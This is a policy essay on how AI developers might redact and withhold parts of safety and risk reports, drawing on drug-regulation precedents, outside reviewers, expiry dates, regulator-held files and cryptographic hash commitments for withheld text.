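Drug trials are designed to detect harm to patients who take the drug as intended, not to find out whether someone could turn it into a weapon. EMA's rules are therefore a poor guide to the attacker column in the table, and the H5N1 papers are a better one.

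AI secrets may also lose their value sooner than a drug's manufacturing process does. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites a 2025 *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. That suggests the company expected the papers to lose much of their commercial value in that time. Reviewers also lose interest in older models as developers replace them.

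### If releasing a model required a licence

A developer's safety file could start to help its competitors win approval if a licensing law such as the proposed MONITOR Act passed.

Test scores would probably still be hard to reuse, because AI models have no equivalent of the bioequivalence study. Models from different developers can behave differently even with the same score. A competitor would have a better case for reusing another developer's scores if it had built its product on that developer's published weights or copied a complete safeguard.

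The tests themselves might be more valuable. Suppose a developer spends $50 million on a test to show that a model can't help build a biological weapon, and the regulator accepts it. If the developer has to publish the test, every later applicant could use it for free, and companies would have less reason to pay for the next one.

Eight years of exclusivity, as for medicines, would be a bad solution because it could keep competitors from using the best available safety test for many generations of models. The American pesticide rule, which lets a company pay to rely on a competitor's study, is a better precedent. A regulator could require payment for a year or two and then let everyone use the test for free.

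With such a rule, developers could publish more of their tests with less harm to themselves. They would still want to keep training methods secret, as drug companies do with manufacturing processes.

### A redaction policy and an outside reader

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research proposes that each developer publish its redaction policy. The policy would let the developer remove key intellectual property that has little bearing on risk, and possibly very dangerous information. The developer would have to clearly flag any redaction that hid something important for judging the risk.

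Outside experts without a financial conflict would then read the full report. They would comment publicly on whether:

- the redactions follow the policy
- they remove key evidence of risk
- each one is reasonable in general.

The last question matters because redactions can comply fully with a bad policy. The experts could also ask for more information and comment on whether they had enough.

METR already does much of this for Anthropic. It has also been open about cuts to its own work, and a list of such cuts takes a few minutes to write. After METR's report on GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed what had been redacted: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato added that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

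Greenblatt's full proposal would cost much more. He calls it somewhat expensive and complex, and suggests that companies practise with pilots first. One possible trigger for the full version would be AI that makes algorithmic progress about 1.5 times as fast. METR's November estimate for Anthropic was about twofold. METR measured progress differently, but its estimate suggests that Anthropic may already have passed Greenblatt's trigger.

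He also expects some companies to respond by "burying [their] head in the sand". If an outsider might publish internal warnings, managers may prefer that nobody write them down. Employees may also share less with an outsider in the office, even one who is no more likely to leak than they are.

Greenblatt suggests letting several groups review the report, to reduce the risk that a reviewer is too friendly to the AI company. Groups might qualify by paying a large deposit, collecting signatures or being appointed by a government. Their members might also have to refuse pay from AI companies for five years. That ban would address conflicts of interest like the job offer to a member of METR's team, but it would deter some of the people best able to understand the evidence.

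Anthropic has also tried using AI to review a risk report. According to The Next Web, the company gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether a draft report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. A model can search far more material than a human reviewer can, and it won't leave to work for a competitor. But Anthropic trained the model, chose what it could see and wrote its instructions, so the model is a poor substitute for an outside reviewer, though it is useful for catching mistakes. The review opened with an acknowledgment of this conflict of interest.

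### Reasons and expiry dates

Sixteen AI companies have already agreed on a rough test for withholding information. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, they promised to be open about how they manage severe risks, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They also promised to give trusted actors, such as their home governments, more detail than they could publish.

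A company has to apply that test passage by passage, because the harms and benefits of publishing differ for each one. For each redaction, it could state the general subject, the harm it expects from publication, who would cause that harm, and why a range or summary wouldn't be enough. This should be manageable, since drug companies proposed an average of about eight commercial redactions per application in EMA's first year, and Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 had only five.

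When explaining why something is withheld would reveal the secret, the company could give the full explanation to the outside reader and a shorter one to the public. A bigger weakness is that a company can write careful explanations and still withhold everything if nobody has the power to reject them.

Each explanation could also have an expiry date. A developer might withhold a compute total for 12 months, then publish it unless it made a new case for secrecy. The figure would come too late to influence the model's release, but readers could still use it to check whether the developer's original summary was fair. A company that expects the public to see an estimate of 1.97 next year has less reason to describe it today as "not yet" two.

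Delayed release has drawbacks, because someone has to review the old files and a series of old compute totals could help a competitor predict the next one. A fixed release date is also wrong for some dangerous details, such as a flaw that the developer never fixed.

### A closed part for a regulator

The EU's documentation form works a little like an active substance master file, in which the manufacturer of a drug ingredient gives regulators details that its customers, the drug companies, don't see. Companies that build on an AI model receive the items meant for them, and the AI Office can obtain others. But the AI Office has to request most of this documentation and may not know which items matter, whereas a medicines regulator gets the confidential details before it makes a decision.

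A developer could instead deposit the closed part with a regulator when it releases a model. This would suit training methods and exact compute figures, which the regulator can check without publishing them. The public would still depend on the regulator's skill and honesty. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for dangerous test details, in which the independent body that sees them writes a statement and the developer includes it in the public report.

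The main drawback is the risk of theft. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. An office holding every leading developer's closed files would be a much more attractive target, so the most valuable files, such as weights, should probably stay with the developer.

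### Sharing safety methods but not capability methods

Developers could publish the methods that make models safer and withhold those that make them more capable. Cotra's hope that companies will learn from one another's safety work depends on something like this.

Companies may not want to share even the safety methods. *On closed-door AI safety research* lists several possible motives for keeping them secret. A developer may want to be known as the safest or to be the first to meet a future regulation, or it may fear criticism for discovering a safeguard and not paying to use it. The essay's author is confident that leading developers keep some safety research internal but much less sure why, and thinks lack of time explains a lot of it. Makers of self-driving cars seem to have a similar problem. In a 2025 study the essay describes, people in that industry regarded safety knowledge from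 crash data as a competitive advantage.

It can also be hard to tell the two kinds of method apart. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, to make models do what people want. A committee classifying the method at the start would probably have called it safety research. But it also helped turn language models into popular chatbots, which brought in money for more capable models.

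A narrower rule might work better. Developers could normally publish methods for testing a model or detecting misbehaviour, and decide case by case whether to publish methods that change how they train it. They would still have to withhold details that would help someone evade a monitor.

Companies can also share methods privately. In March 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum to exchange information on threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities of concern. The agreement's public description doesn't appear to cover safeguards. Private exchange protects sensitive details from attackers, but it leaves out academics and smaller companies.

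### Proving that a withheld file hasn't changed

Several of these proposals depend on someone reading the withheld text months or years later. That reader needs to know the developer hasn't edited it in the meantime. A cryptographic hash commitment, like the one *Evaluation Cards* suggests for test plans, can show this.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a code of fixed length. The same file always produces the same code, and a tiny change to the file produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code.

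Suppose a developer wants to withhold a file that contains only the character "3", the number of times its monitoring failed last year.

1. The developer runs the file through SHA-256, a standard hash function, and gets a code of 64 characters that begins with 4e074085.
2. It publishes the whole code in its risk report, and an independent archive saves a dated copy.
3. A year later, it gives the file to a regulator.
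4. The regulator runs the file through SHA-256 and compares the result with the published code. If the developer has changed the "3" to a "2", the new code begins with d4735e3a, and the regulator can see that the file is different.

In this version, a competitor could discover the number by running every number from 0 to 9 through SHA-256 and seeing which one produces the published code. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before step 1 and keeping the string secret until step 3. With 128 random bits, the competitor would have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible strings to try for each number.

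In a real report, the developer could hash each redacted passage separately, with its own random string. It could later reveal one passage and prove that it was the original without revealing the others.

Anthropic already publishes hashes for security flaws that its models find in other people's software (Anthropic, 2026). On 2 November its public ledger had 7,349 entries. At first, an entry shows only a hash and a date. Once Anthropic has reported the flaw to the software's maintainers, the entry also shows how serious the flaw is. The software is named only when the disclosure period ends. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the hash stays in the ledger, so the company can't quietly drop a finding that turned out to be wrong. Anthropic could use the same system for redacted passages in its risk reports.

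The dates in the ledger are weaker evidence because Anthropic takes them from its own records and says they can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. A copy saved by someone else is better evidence of when a commitment was made.

A matching hash proves only that the file is the one the developer committed to. If the monitoring failed 12 times but an employee wrote "3", the regulator's check in step 4 would still succeed. To find the error, someone would have to compare the file with the monitoring logs.
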